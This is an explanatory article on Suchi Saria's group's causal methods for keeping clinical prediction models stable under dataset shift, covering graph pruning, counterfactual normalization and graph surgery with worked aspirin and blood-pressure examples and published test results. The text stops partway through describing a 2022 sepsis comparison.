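# Suchi Saria's work on predictive models that stay reliable when the environment changes

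## Why models fail in new places, and how to write down what will change

A predictive model estimates an unknown quantity, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, from recorded data, such as an X-ray or a blood test. The quantity it predicts is called the target, written T. Developers fit the model to past cases and then use it on new ones. The standard methods assume that old and new cases come from the same distribution, but often they do not. Dataset shift is the difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. An environment is a place or period with its own data distribution, such as one hospital in one year.

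Suchi Saria is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who works on machine learning for medicine. She also founded Bayesian Health, whose software flags high-risk hospital patients. The host of a National Science Foundation lecture introduced her as the company's chief executive.

Her group's work on shift began with *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017), which showed that the risk scores of ordinary models depend on how doctors happened to treat the patients in the training data. Three methods followed. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) corrects a measurement for influences that change. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) presents graph surgery, which predicts as if someone had set the changing variable from outside. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) no longer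 requires the developer to know the whole causal structure beforehand. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) puts these and competing methods into one scheme and compares what each can guarantee.

### What goes wrong in hospitals

A shift can be as ordinary as a change in when doctors order blood tests. In a set of slides, *Proactively Addressing Failures to Engineer Reliable Machine Learning Systems*, Subbaswamy describes a model that predicted an adverse event from laboratory data. The model was trained on data from 2011 to 2013 and did very well on data from 2014, but its performance fell steeply on data from 2015. Clinicians had changed their ordering habits, and the model depended on when they measured lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. The slides contain no accuracy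 figures, so the size of the fall is unknown. Because the model did well on the 2014 data, a careful developer who held back that year for testing would have cleared it for use.

Ordering times carry information, since a doctor who wants a test at three in the morning is usually worried about the patient. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a study of one hospital's records in which the timing of the order predicted three-year mortality better than the result did for 68% of laboratory tests. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, give a figure of up to 86% for the same study. But the timing reflects the hospital's policies and its doctors' preferences, which differ from one hospital to another.

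The same thing happens with images. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a model to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. It was very accurate on new patients at the medical centre that developed it and much less accurate at similar centres elsewhere. Subbaswamy and colleagues attributed the drop to differences in image style. The text, orientation and colouring of an image varied with the equipment, the hospital's policies and the technician's preferences, and the model had learned to associate these features with pneumonia. Finlayson and colleagues cite the same study but give a different cause, that pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Both explanations can be true, and the drop in accuracy alone is not enough to determine which applies.

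Their supplement, which Saria co-wrote, has many more such cases. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the data management software changed. Another, which predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis, had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital but 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

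Real hospitals tend to differ in several ways at once, but a simulation can change one thing. Schulam and Saria ran a simulation that changed treatment policy. They had in mind a 2015 finding by Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model rated asthmatics as less likely to die of pneumonia because the hospital sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the score to decide who could go home would have sent home the wrong people.

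In the simulation, a marker tracks each patient's health over 24 hours, and treatment raises it for two hours. Doctors treat more often when the marker looks bad under one policy, and when it looks good under the other. Schulam and Saria trained the same ordinary model on data from each policy, then scored the same test patients with both versions. The risk scores, which run from 0 to 1, differed by 0.083 on average for the same person, and AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.832. The scores of an alternative model, which estimated what would happen without treatment, changed by only 0.001. But in a third run, treatment depended on the patient's type, which the data did not record, and the alternative model's scores changed by 0.128. The patient's type was an unobserved confounder, which is a common cause of two variables that is missing from the data. The methods from 2018 onwards mostly try to deal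 with unobserved confounders.

### Four ways to respond

A developer must first choose whether to wait for data from the new site. Methods that wait, which Subbaswamy and Saria called reactive in 2018, typically take new patients' features, without known outcomes, and give more weight to the training cases that resemble them. This fits the model to the site that will use it, which is a good reason to use these methods when such data exist, but often they don't. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, point out that nobody can collect data from every possible site at training time, and that the site may be unspecified or lie in the future, just as a developer in 2013 could not have had data on ordering habits in 2015.

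Any other method has to prepare the model in advance. One approach assumes that the new data will differ from the old by no more than a set amount, and keeps the worst error within that range small. Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed in 2018, works this way. It needs an "anchor", a variable that nothing else in the causal graph affects, and a setting for the largest shift to guard against. With a bound, the model can keep using relationships that shift only a little, and lose little accuracy. But the guarantee doesn't cover shifts larger than the bound. Subbaswamy and colleagues think that bounds are hard to specify accurately, and that failures in fields like medicine are too serious to rely on bounds.

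A developer with data from several environments can instead use an algorithm to look for what stayed the same across them. Causal transfer learning, by Mateo Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018), searches for a subset of the features whose relationship to T is the same in every training set. Invariant risk minimization, by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), learns a transformation of the features such that the same classifier is best in every training environment. Neither requires medical knowledge from the developer, which is an advantage. Methods of this kind often guarantee the smallest possible worst-case error at sites that resemble a mixture of the training sites.

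Saria's group instead asks the developer to declare which parts of the process behind the data are likely to change, then builds a predictor that does not depend on them, however large the change. The group's main reason is that users can then know which changes the model is designed to handle. In Subbaswamy and Saria's X-ray example, suppose the training hospitals had different equipment but happened to follow the same imaging protocols. An algorithm that looks for invariance will then produce a model that is stable when equipment changes but not when protocols do, and its developers will not know this. At a hospital that takes more of its X-rays from back to front, the model can be wrong by any amount, without warning. If the developer has listed the expected changes, a hospital can check whether the list covers its own peculiarities.

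That argument is good but limited. It gives no reason to expect better predictions, and the guarantee is incomplete if the developer forgets a shift or gets the causal structure wrong. Declaring shifts also takes expertise that the data-driven methods don't require, and each shift added to the list may leave the model with less information.

### The aspirin example

The language for these declarations is the causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a cycle. In their 2019 paper Subbaswamy and colleagues introduce it with a model that has to diagnose lung cancer (T) from two things on record, whether the patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Smoking matters as well but is missing from the data. The graph has four arrows:

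- smoking → lung cancer, because smoking raises the risk;
- smoking → aspirin, because smoking is also a risk factor for heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers as a result;
- lung cancer → chest pain;
- aspirin → chest pain, because aspirin relieves it.

Each variable has a mechanism, the process that produces it from its direct causes, and the product of the mechanisms is the distribution of all the variables together. With K for smoking, A for aspirin and C for chest pain:

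P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A)

A developer can ask whether each of the four factors will be the same in the next hospital. The effect of lung cancer and aspirin on chest pain, P(C | T, A), is physiology and should be the same anywhere. The habit of giving aspirin to smokers, P(A | K), is local practice. Aspirin is therefore a mutable variable, one whose mechanism the developer expects to differ between environments. To record this, the developer adds a node S with a single arrow into aspirin. S is a selection variable, and a causal graph with such nodes is a selection diagram, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2011. Each value of S stands for one environment's prescribing policy, so the diagram describes a family of hospitals that share three of the factors and may differ in any way in the fourth. Leaving S off the other variables assumes that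 their mechanisms don't change. This diagram therefore assumes that smoking is equally common everywhere, which a developer might well doubt.

A predictor that uses a set of features Z is stable if the environment makes no further difference to it:

P(T | Z, S) = P(T | Z)

The relationship the model learned in one hospital then holds in every hospital the graph allows. In the aspirin example, an ordinary model, which uses all the features with no protection against shift, fails this test.

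### Why pruning leaves no features

The simplest way to make a model stable is graph pruning, which leaves out features until the rest form a stable set. A set is stable if every path between S and T in the graph is closed, meaning that it carries no information. A path that runs straight through a variable X (→ X →) or forks at it (← X →) is open there unless the model uses X. If two arrows meet at X (→ X ←), X is a common effect, and the path is closed there unless the model uses X or something that X causes.

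The rule for common effects is the less obvious of the two. Aspirin has two causes here, the patient's smoking and the hospital's policy. These are unrelated among all patients, so knowing the hospital doesn't help predict whether a patient smokes. Among patients on aspirin, it does help. A patient on aspirin very probably smokes if the hospital gives it almost exclusively to smokers, but may well not if the hospital gives it out freely. Since smoking helps predict lung cancer, a model that learned at the first hospital to treat aspirin as a sign of cancer will overestimate the risk of aspirin takers at the second.

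Using chest pain alone does not avoid the problem. Aspirin affects chest pain, so chest pain gives some information about who received aspirin, which is enough to open the same path through smoking. Lung cancer also affects chest pain, so using chest pain opens a second path, through chest pain itself. Clinically, the absence of pain is less reassuring at a hospital where many patients take a drug that dulls it. If the model uses both features, including aspirin closes the path through chest pain but leaves the one through smoking open.

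| Features in the model | Open paths between policy (S) and lung cancer (T) | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | yes |
| aspirin | S → aspirin ← smoking → T | no |
| chest pain | S → aspirin ← smoking → T; S → aspirin → chest pain ← T | no |
| aspirin and chest pain | S → aspirin ← smoking → T | no |

The only stable feature set is the empty one, so the pruned model predicts the overall rate of lung cancer for every patient. This prediction is stable but useless for diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.5. Pruning removes every feature because smoking is an unobserved confounder. If the hospital had recorded it, conditioning on smoking would block the path at the fork, and a model with all three features would be stable. Subbaswamy and Saria found the same structure in 2018 with smoking, beta blockers and meningitis, and pruning removed every feature there too. If the mechanism behind T itself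 varies, so that S points at T, even the overall rate changes from place to place and no stable set exists.

Stability therefore doesn't show how accurate a model is, so accuracy has to be measured separately. Besides AUROC, one measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of flagged patients who truly have the condition) over all levels of recall (the share of true cases that the model catches). For models that predict a quantity, a common measure is mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual values, so lower is better.

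Pruning also discards more than it needs to. The effect of cancer and aspirin on chest pain is the same in every hospital, but a model without those two features cannot use it. Keeping it requires a distribution that does not depend on the prescribing policy, which Pearl's do operation provides. The notation do(A) stands for the distribution that would hold if someone set aspirin from outside, which in the graph deletes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from S. Such a distribution is identifiable if it can be computed from the observed training data, given the graph, and unobserved confounders sometimes make this impossible.

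## Counterfactual normalization: correcting a measurement for influences that change

Pruning discards a measurement such as chest pain because hospitals differ in how they prescribe a drug that alters it. Counterfactual normalization, which Subbaswamy and Saria introduced in 2018, estimates what the measurement would have been without the drug and gives the model that value instead. Their example is a model that diagnoses meningitis from blood pressure and beta blocker use. Both meningitis and beta blockers lower blood pressure. As in the aspirin example, smoking is an unobserved confounder of the illness and the drug, and prescribing habits differ between hospitals.

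### Finding the vulnerable variables

The developer starts with a causal graph and all the features, then looks for unstable paths, which are open paths to T that include a relationship the developer expects to change. Some run through an unobserved confounder, such as smoking. Others run through a selection-bias variable, which records whether a patient was included in the training data and is different from the selection variable S in a selection diagram. If treatment and illness both affect inclusion, then inclusion is their common effect, and training only on included patients opens the path between them. A feature with an unstable path to T is called a vulnerable variable.

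The search checks shorter paths before longer ones. The path beta blockers ← smoking → meningitis has two arrows, so the search drops beta blockers first. This opens a longer path, blood pressure ← beta blockers ← smoking → meningitis, which was closed while the model used beta blockers, so the search drops blood pressure next. Subbaswamy and Saria proved that any unstable path opened by dropping a variable is longer than those the search has already checked, so a single pass is enough.

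### Splitting a measurement in two

At this point the model has no features left. The method reconsiders the dropped variables one at a time, effects before causes. A variable can return unchanged if its unstable path ran through a common effect that the search has since dropped, because dropping that effect closed the path. Blood pressure can return only in a corrected form.

Node-splitting replaces blood pressure in the graph with two nodes. The first is the corrected pressure, the pressure the patient would have had without beta blockers. It keeps the arrow from meningitis but loses the arrow from the drug. The second is the pressure on the monitor, which the corrected pressure and the drug fully determine. The model uses only the corrected pressure, so the unstable path through the drug no longer reaches any of its features, and the model can still use the effect of meningitis on blood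 pressure. Because counterfactual predictors can remove one arrow and leave the others, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, later ranked them as more precise than interventional ones.

Node-splitting works if every unstable path enters the variable through a recorded cause. It fails for beta blockers because their unstable path enters through smoking, which isn't recorded, so its influence can't be subtracted. It also fails if an unstable path leaves the variable through one of its effects, as when treatment and illness both affect who is in the data, because correcting a variable removes only the influence of its causes. The model excludes variables that node-splitting can't correct.

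### An invented example

Suppose that blood pressure follows this equation, in which the numbers are invented and meningitis and beta blockers each count as 1 if present and 0 if not:

pressure = 120 − 30 · meningitis − 15 · beta blockers + noise

The corrected pressure adds back the effect of the drug:

corrected pressure = pressure + 15 · beta blockers = 120 − 30 · meningitis + noise

Two patients have a reading of 100. The first takes no beta blockers, so the corrected value is still 100, which is nearer to the 90 typical of meningitis than to the healthy 120. The second takes beta blockers, so the corrected value is 115, which is nearer to the healthy value.

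An ordinary model that sees both pressure and drug use can learn the same subtraction. The difference lies in what else it learns. Write the odds of meningitis as the probability that a patient has it divided by the probability that the patient doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives

odds(T | pressure, drug) = odds(T | drug) · P(pressure | T, drug) / P(pressure | no T, drug)

The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the corrected pressure and is the same at every hospital. But odds(T | drug) depends on who gets beta blockers, which varies from hospital to hospital, so the corrected model uses the overall odds of meningitis instead.

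Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and 20% of the patients at each hospital have meningitis. Among patients on beta blockers, 40% have it at the training hospital and 10% at the new one. For the patient on the drug with a reading of 100, the ordinary model predicts a 15% risk at both hospitals. This is correct at the training hospital, but the true risk at the new one is 3%. The corrected model predicts 6% at both, which is more accurate at the new hospital but less accurate at the training hospital, where drug use was a useful clue.

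The subtraction works only if the effects add without interacting. If beta blockers lowered pressure by 15 in healthy people but by only 5 in people with meningitis, the second patient's corrected value would be 115 without meningitis and 105 with it, so the developer would have to know the diagnosis to make the correction. In their 2019 paper on graph surgery, Subbaswamy and colleagues called linear mechanisms a strong assumption. But an effect can follow a curve, like one in the 2018 simulation below, as long as it adds to the others.

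Epidemiologists looking for genes that affect blood pressure make the same kind of correction, commonly adding 10 or 15 mmHg to the systolic pressure of everyone on treatment. Yap, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusting for Medication Use in GWAS*, compared this with other corrections in 407,960 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. One alternative took the average effect of each drug class from 354 randomised trials, such as 9.2 mmHg for beta blockers, and added up the effects for people on several drugs. Yap and colleagues warn that assuming one effect for everyone may oversimplify. Still, a developer who takes the size of the correction from trials doesn't have to estimate it from the training data.

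The equation for the measurement must also hold at the new hospital. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient. Giving more weight to some of the training cases doesn't help, so the measurements need to be calibrated. Counterfactual normalization could not have corrected for those monitors either, because the training data contain no information about their readings.

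Correcting only the training data is also not enough. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues proved this for linear models in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (2020). An uncorrected measurement from a new patient still contains the confounder's influence, so the model's error changes with the association between confounder and target, even if the model was trained on corrected data. They simulated nine test sets in which this association ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Correcting both the training and the test data kept the error constant, provided the target varied by the same amount in each set, but correcting only the training data did not. The corrected features in that simulation are exactly those of counterfactual normalization. A hospital that uses such a model must therefore record each patient's beta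 blocker use, even though drug use is not a feature of the model.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues also point out that counterfactual normalization requires the full causal graph. Their own method, at least for linear models, needs only a list of the confounders.

### Tests in simulated hospitals

Subbaswamy and Saria first tested the method on a linear simulation with a numerical T. They trained the models in one environment and tested them in 100 others, which differed only in how strongly the unobserved confounder affected a recorded variable. The ordinary model's mean squared error grew roughly with the square of the change. The corrected model's error stayed the same across environments, although the ordinary model did better in some of them. A model given the confounder as an input was also stable, and more accurate than the corrected model.

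Subbaswamy and Saria's second simulation had two hospitals. At the first, a hidden factor made both the illness and a chronic condition more likely, and patients with the condition had usually been treated more recently. At the second, the hidden factor made the condition less likely, and the timing of treatment was unrelated to the condition. The chronic condition was therefore a sign of illness at the first hospital but of health at the second. Blood pressure followed the same equation at both, which included a treatment effect that faded over the hours. Subbaswamy and Saria fitted this equation to 1,600 patients from the first hospital, then corrected everyone's blood pressure for both treatment and the chronic condition.

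| Features in the model | AUROC, training hospital | AUROC, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| blood pressure, treatment, chronic condition (ordinary model) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| corrected pressure only | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| corrected pressure and all three original features | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The corrected model did slightly better than the ordinary one even at the training hospital, despite using less information. This is probably because the ordinary model was a logistic regression, which combines its features linearly and could not represent the fading effect of treatment, which the correction had already accounted for. The third model's results show that correcting a measurement is not enough if the vulnerable variables stay in the model.

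This was a favourable test, because the fitted equation had the same form as the one that generated the data. Subbaswamy and Saria then simulated worse estimates by adding random error to the true corrected pressures. The error's standard deviation ranged from 0.05 to 1; for comparison, the illness changed blood pressure by 0.5. With small errors, the model without vulnerable variables did better at the new hospital than the model that kept them, but with large errors it did worse, because the noise obscured the information in the blood pressure.

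That result is hard for a developer to act on, because they have no data from the new hospital and can't easily tell which case applies. They can't find out by comparing the models at the training hospital, where the model with the vulnerable variables did better at every level of error.

### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method on real patients by using records from their own institution's hospital to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Of the 27,633 patients, 388 had sepsis with failure of the blood system. They corrected the international normalized ratio (INR), a measure of how readily blood clots. Treatments such as anticoagulants and plasma transfusions change the INR, as do chronic conditions such as liver disease.

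Subbaswamy and Saria created the shift artificially. In each of 100 runs, they set aside a third of the patients as the unbiased population. From the rest, they discarded, with 90% probability, each patient who had received any of five types of treatment but did not have sepsis. This made treatment a much stronger sign of sepsis in the remaining data than in the hospital as a whole. The treatments were vulnerable and could not be corrected, because the path connecting them to sepsis began with one of their effects, whether the patient was in the data. INR was vulnerable only through the treatments, which were recorded, so the method could correct it.

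Selection depended on treatment and sepsis but not on INR itself, so the equation for INR still held in the biased data. Because there were so few cases, Subbaswamy and Saria estimated the equation by combining the data with prior expectations about which treatments and conditions raise or lower INR, and by roughly how much. They also added a flexible term to capture whatever the simple sum of effects missed. The correction subtracted only the simple effects, so any more complicated influence of treatment remained in the corrected INR.

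On biased test data, the ordinary model had an AUPRC of 0.45 and the corrected model 0.38. On unbiased data, the ordinary model fell to 0.24 and the corrected model to 0.30. AUROC changed much less, falling from 0.98 to 0.95 for the ordinary model and staying at 0.96 for the corrected one. When sepsis is this rare, a model can rank most patients correctly and still raise mostly false alarms, which lowers AUPRC but has little effect on AUROC. Part of the fall in AUPRC is probably because sepsis was rarer in the unbiased population (1.4%, compared with 2% in the biased one), which lowers precision even if a model works equally well. This doesn't affect the comparison of 0.30 with 0.24, because both models were tested on the same patients.

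A third model, given both the corrected INR and the vulnerable variables, scored the same as the ordinary model on both populations. Subbaswamy and Saria suggest that the misleading association created by selection was so strong that the model never learned to use the corrected value.

Making the model stable lowered its performance from 0.45 to 0.38 on data like the training data. In the published paper's abstract, Subbaswamy and Saria called the accuracy loss in training "minimal". In a revised version, they changed this to "some", which fits the sepsis result better.

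The study used real patients, drugs and blood tests, so it is evidence that a rough additive correction can help outside a simulation. It is much weaker evidence that the method would protect a model that moves to another hospital. Subbaswamy and Saria created the shift themselves, so they knew exactly how to draw it in the graph, whereas a developer has to guess. All the patients also came from one hospital, so nothing else changed at the same time.

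The real-data test by Chaibub Neto and colleagues has the same weakness. They used phone motion data to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from people without it, and picked one test set so that the association between age and disease was the reverse of that in the training data. Performance dropped much less when they corrected for age in both the training and test data than when they adjusted only the training data. On test data where this association was unchanged, every adjusted model did worse than the unadjusted one, because age helped predict the disease there.

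## Graph surgery: predicting as if the changing variable had been set from outside

Counterfactual normalization works only if the causes of a measurement have additive effects. Graph surgery, which Subbaswamy and colleagues introduced in 2019, doesn't need this assumption. In the lung cancer example, it leaves chest pain and aspirin use unchanged and predicts cancer as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use from outside to its recorded value. Prescribing habits then can't affect the prediction, because this intervention, written do(A), deletes every arrow into aspirin in the causal graph.

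### The algorithm

The developer provides a selection diagram and training data. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Mark the mutable variables. These are the recorded variables that a selection variable points at, either directly or through unobserved variables. In the example, this is aspirin.
2. Choose a subset of the other features, and write down the distribution of T given that subset, with the mutable variables set by do. If the subset is chest pain, this is P(T | C, do(A)).
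3. Test whether this distribution is identifiable. The ID algorithm, which Jin Tian and Judea Pearl developed in 2002, either returns a formula that uses only the distribution of the training data or reports that no such formula exists.
4. Normalise the formula by dividing it by its sum over all values of T, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Fit the formula to the training data and measure its error on held-out data from the same source.
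6. Repeat this for every subset and keep the candidate with the lowest error.

In the aspirin example, the formula follows from the product of the four mechanisms. The do operation deletes P(A | K), the habit of giving aspirin to smokers. Adding up over smokers and non-smokers then gives

P(T, C | do(A)) = Σ_K P(K) · P(T | K) · P(C | T, A) = P(T) · P(C | T, A)

Smoking has dropped out, so it doesn't matter that the hospital never recorded it. The developer can estimate the two remaining factors with any machine learning method.

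Sometimes no formula exists. Suppose aspirin itself lowered the risk of lung cancer. Because people who take aspirin also smoke more, no amount of data without smoking records could separate the effect of aspirin from that of smoking. The algorithm therefore also tries each subset with T set from outside, which here leaves only P(C | T, A).

Subbaswamy and colleagues proved that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any predictor it returns is stable if the graph is right. They also proved that it is complete for this class of predictors, so if it returns nothing, no stable surgery predictor exists. Pruning is a special case of surgery because every stable feature set corresponds to some interventional distribution. Surgery therefore works wherever pruning does, and also in cases like the aspirin example, where pruning leaves no features.

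The search is slow because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. With 20 features, there are over a million subsets, and each needs a run of the ID algorithm. *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure* (Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu, 2023) replaced this search with an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially. The algorithm collects the causes of T that are linked to it by unobserved confounding. If no selection variable points into this group, using do to set the causes of the group that lie outside it always gives an identifiable distribution. The algorithm does the same for the effects of T, and adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowers the error most.

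This algorithm finds at least one surgery predictor if any exists, but not necessarily the best. It also fails if T is mutable, a case the 2019 algorithm can handle. In a test with a two-minute limit, both algorithms scored 0.80 on a network of 11 variables. On a network of 37 variables, the faster one scored 0.83, while the exhaustive search scored 0.57 because it ran out of time before finding its best predictor. Lee and colleagues also noticed that the 2019 algorithm, as published, applies the do operator only to the mutable variables (and sometimes T), whereas its proofs assume a search that also tries applying it to other variables.

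### The aspirin example with numbers

In this invented example, half of all patients smoke, and 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have lung cancer, so 20% of patients have it overall. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, while the new hospital gives it to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers. Among patients who don't take aspirin, 90% of those with cancer and 20% of those without it have chest pain. Among patients who take aspirin, the rates are 50% and 10%.

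For a patient on aspirin who has chest pain, P(T) · P(C | T, A) is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 with cancer and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 without it. Normalising gives a cancer risk of 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56 at both hospitals.

The true risk differs between the hospitals because the relationship between aspirin and smoking differs. At the training hospital, 80% of aspirin takers smoke, so 26% of them have cancer, and the true risk for this patient is 0.64. At the new hospital, only 20% of aspirin takers smoke, so 14% have cancer, and the true risk is 0.45. The ordinary model predicts 0.64 at both. The table also gives each model's mean squared error over all patients.

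| Model | Prediction for this patient | Error, training hospital | Error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.64 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| pruned (no features) | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| graph surgery | 0.56 | 0.124 | 0.112 |
| graph surgery, cancer also mutable | 0.83 | 0.166 | 0.162 |

Graph surgery loses very little accuracy at the training hospital and gains more at the new one. Although the method is stable, its error still differs between the two hospitals because some hospitals have more patients who are hard to diagnose.

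Graph surgery gives the predictions an ordinary model would learn at a hospital that decided who got aspirin by tossing a coin. In 2022, Subbaswamy and colleagues proved more generally that setting a variable with the do-operator is equivalent to training in an environment where that variable is uniformly random, regardless of what usually causes it.

### When the disease rate also changes

The example has so far assumed that smoking is equally common everywhere. A developer who doubts this can draw a selection variable that points at smoking. Smoking affects both aspirin use and lung cancer, so both become mutable. Pruning can't help. Surgery still works, but it has to drop the base rate P(T), which now varies, and use only P(C | T, A). For the same patient, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83.

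This would be the right answer if half of the patients had cancer, but only 20% do. Dropping the base rate multiplies every patient's odds of cancer by four. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so it is just as good for deciding whom to examine first. But the predicted risks are much too high, and the table shows their mean squared error is worse than that of predicting 20% for everyone. A hospital that knows its own cancer rate can put it back into the formula.

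### The blood-pressure example again

When effects are additive, surgery and counterfactual normalization can give the same predictor. In the meningitis example, the corrected model combines the overall rate of meningitis with the probability of the reading given the illness and the drug. This is the surgery formula, P(T) · P(pressure | T, drug), so both methods give a risk of 6% for the patient on beta blockers with a reading of 100.

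Surgery also handles the case where the correction failed, in which beta blockers lower pressure by 15 in healthy people but by only 5 in people with meningitis. The typical reading for someone on the drug is then 105 without meningitis and 85 with it. Surgery compares the reading of 100 with both values and gives a 14% risk of meningitis.

### Tests on simulated data and bike rentals

In 2019, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin graph with numerical variables and linear mechanisms. They varied how strongly smoking affected aspirin use, and compared surgery with ordinary regression and with causal transfer learning, which looks for a stable set of features. They trained surgery on 1,000 cases from one environment, and the other methods on 10,000 cases from ten environments.

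Ordinary regression had the lowest error near the training environments, but its error grew quickly further away, while surgery's stayed about the same. Causal transfer learning should have rejected every feature, but it kept all of them in 70% of the 500 runs, which made it equivalent to ordinary regression. When Subbaswamy and colleagues varied the effect of smoking on lung cancer instead, only surgery was consistently stable.

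This shows that the method works as the theory predicts if the graph is right. It is weaker evidence of how often a developer would benefit, because the shifts were enormous. In the aspirin test, the effect of smoking was typically around 1 in training but ranged from −100 to 100 in the test environments.

The test on real data used 17,379 hourly records from a bike rental scheme. The models predicted the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feeling" temperature, wind speed and humidity. For each of two years, Subbaswamy and colleagues trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth. They didn't know the true graph, so they proposed one in which temperature, wind and humidity were mutable and unobserved factors related to time confounded the weather and the rentals. They also compared anchor regression, which protects against shifts up to a set size. The table gives mean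 squared errors.

| Test data | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
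| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases and the highest in two. Subbaswamy and colleagues called this competitive, and pointed out that surgery tended to beat ordinary regression where ordinary regression did badly, in seasons 3 and 4. But ordinary regression had its highest error in season 3 of year 2, where surgery's error was much higher. Surgery's average error over the eight cases was 34.7, versus 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. Surgery also had the highest single error in the table, which is disappointing for a method meant to prevent large failures.

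The test can't show why, but the proposed graph may be wrong, or the seasons may differ too little for full protection to help. Subbaswamy and colleagues thought anchor regression's assumption of limited shifts was reasonable for these data. Surgery also lost information here because its formula averages over temperature instead of using the temperature recorded for each hour.

### Is surgery the best stable predictor?

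Subbaswamy and colleagues described surgery as the optimal stable predictor. This is true in a narrow sense, since the algorithm tries every candidate of its kind and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. It doesn't follow that surgery is minimax optimal, with the smallest possible error in the worst environment. The 2019 paper proves this, for regression with squared error, only if the predictor that uses all the non-mutable features is identifiable and meets one of two conditions:

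- it is the same as predicting from some stable set of features, so that pruning would have found it too; or
- its predictions don't depend on the values of the mutable variables.

The proof uses an environment in which the mutable variables no longer respond to their usual causes. No predictor has a lower error there than the surgery predictor. If the surgery predictor's output does not depend on the mutable variables, its error there is the same as in the original environment, so every other predictor has an error at least that large in at least one environment.

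Suppose a drug affects recovery only through its level in the blood, which the hospital measures. Doctors tend to give the drug to sicker patients. If illness severity is unrecorded and prescribing is mutable, no stable feature set exists. Surgery averages over who received the drug and predicts from the blood level alone, so it is minimax optimal. The aspirin example meets neither condition. For a patient with chest pain, surgery predicts 0.56 if the patient takes aspirin and 0.53 if not, so its prediction depends on the mutable variable.

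In 2022 Subbaswamy and colleagues showed that surgery is not minimax optimal in general. They ranked stable predictors in three levels by how precisely each can remove an unstable influence. Conditional predictors, which include pruned models, can only leave out features. Interventional predictors, such as surgery, delete every arrow into a variable. Counterfactual predictors can delete or replace a single arrow. Suppose the effect of illness on how many blood tests a patient gets varies between hospitals, but the effect of age is the same everywhere. Surgery deletes both influences, while a counterfactual predictor can keep the influence of age. However, counterfactual predictors need further assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, and these can't always be checked, even with an experiment.

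For classification with a bounded error measure, they proved that the minimax optimal predictor is the one an ordinary model would learn in the least favourable environment, where the best possible model does worst. Surgery corresponds to the environment where the mutable variable is uniformly random, which need not be the least favourable one. In their counterexample, T is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and T affects a mutable variable W. A third variable is always 1 when W and T differ, and is 1 half of the time when they agree. When the third variable is 1, surgery gives a probability of 1/3 that W and T agree. In an environment where W and T always agree, surgery has a mean squared error of 0.22. A predictor that replaces the 1/3 with 0.41 has an error of 0.17 in every environment.

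### Worst case or average?

Subbaswamy and colleagues then compared the three levels on 278,947 emergency visits to their own institution's hospital, of which 2.3% involved sepsis. The models used vital signs, age, gender and lactate. Doctors had measured lactate in only 11% of visits, and whether they measured it was itself a clue to sepsis. To imitate hospitals with different testing habits, Subbaswamy and colleagues reweighted the patients in the test data, simulating 100 policies for ordering lactate tests.

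The conditional model left out lactate. For the surgery model, they weighted the training patients as if doctors had ordered the test at random. For the counterfactual model, they alternated between finding the ordering policy that made the model perform worst and refitting the model to that policy.

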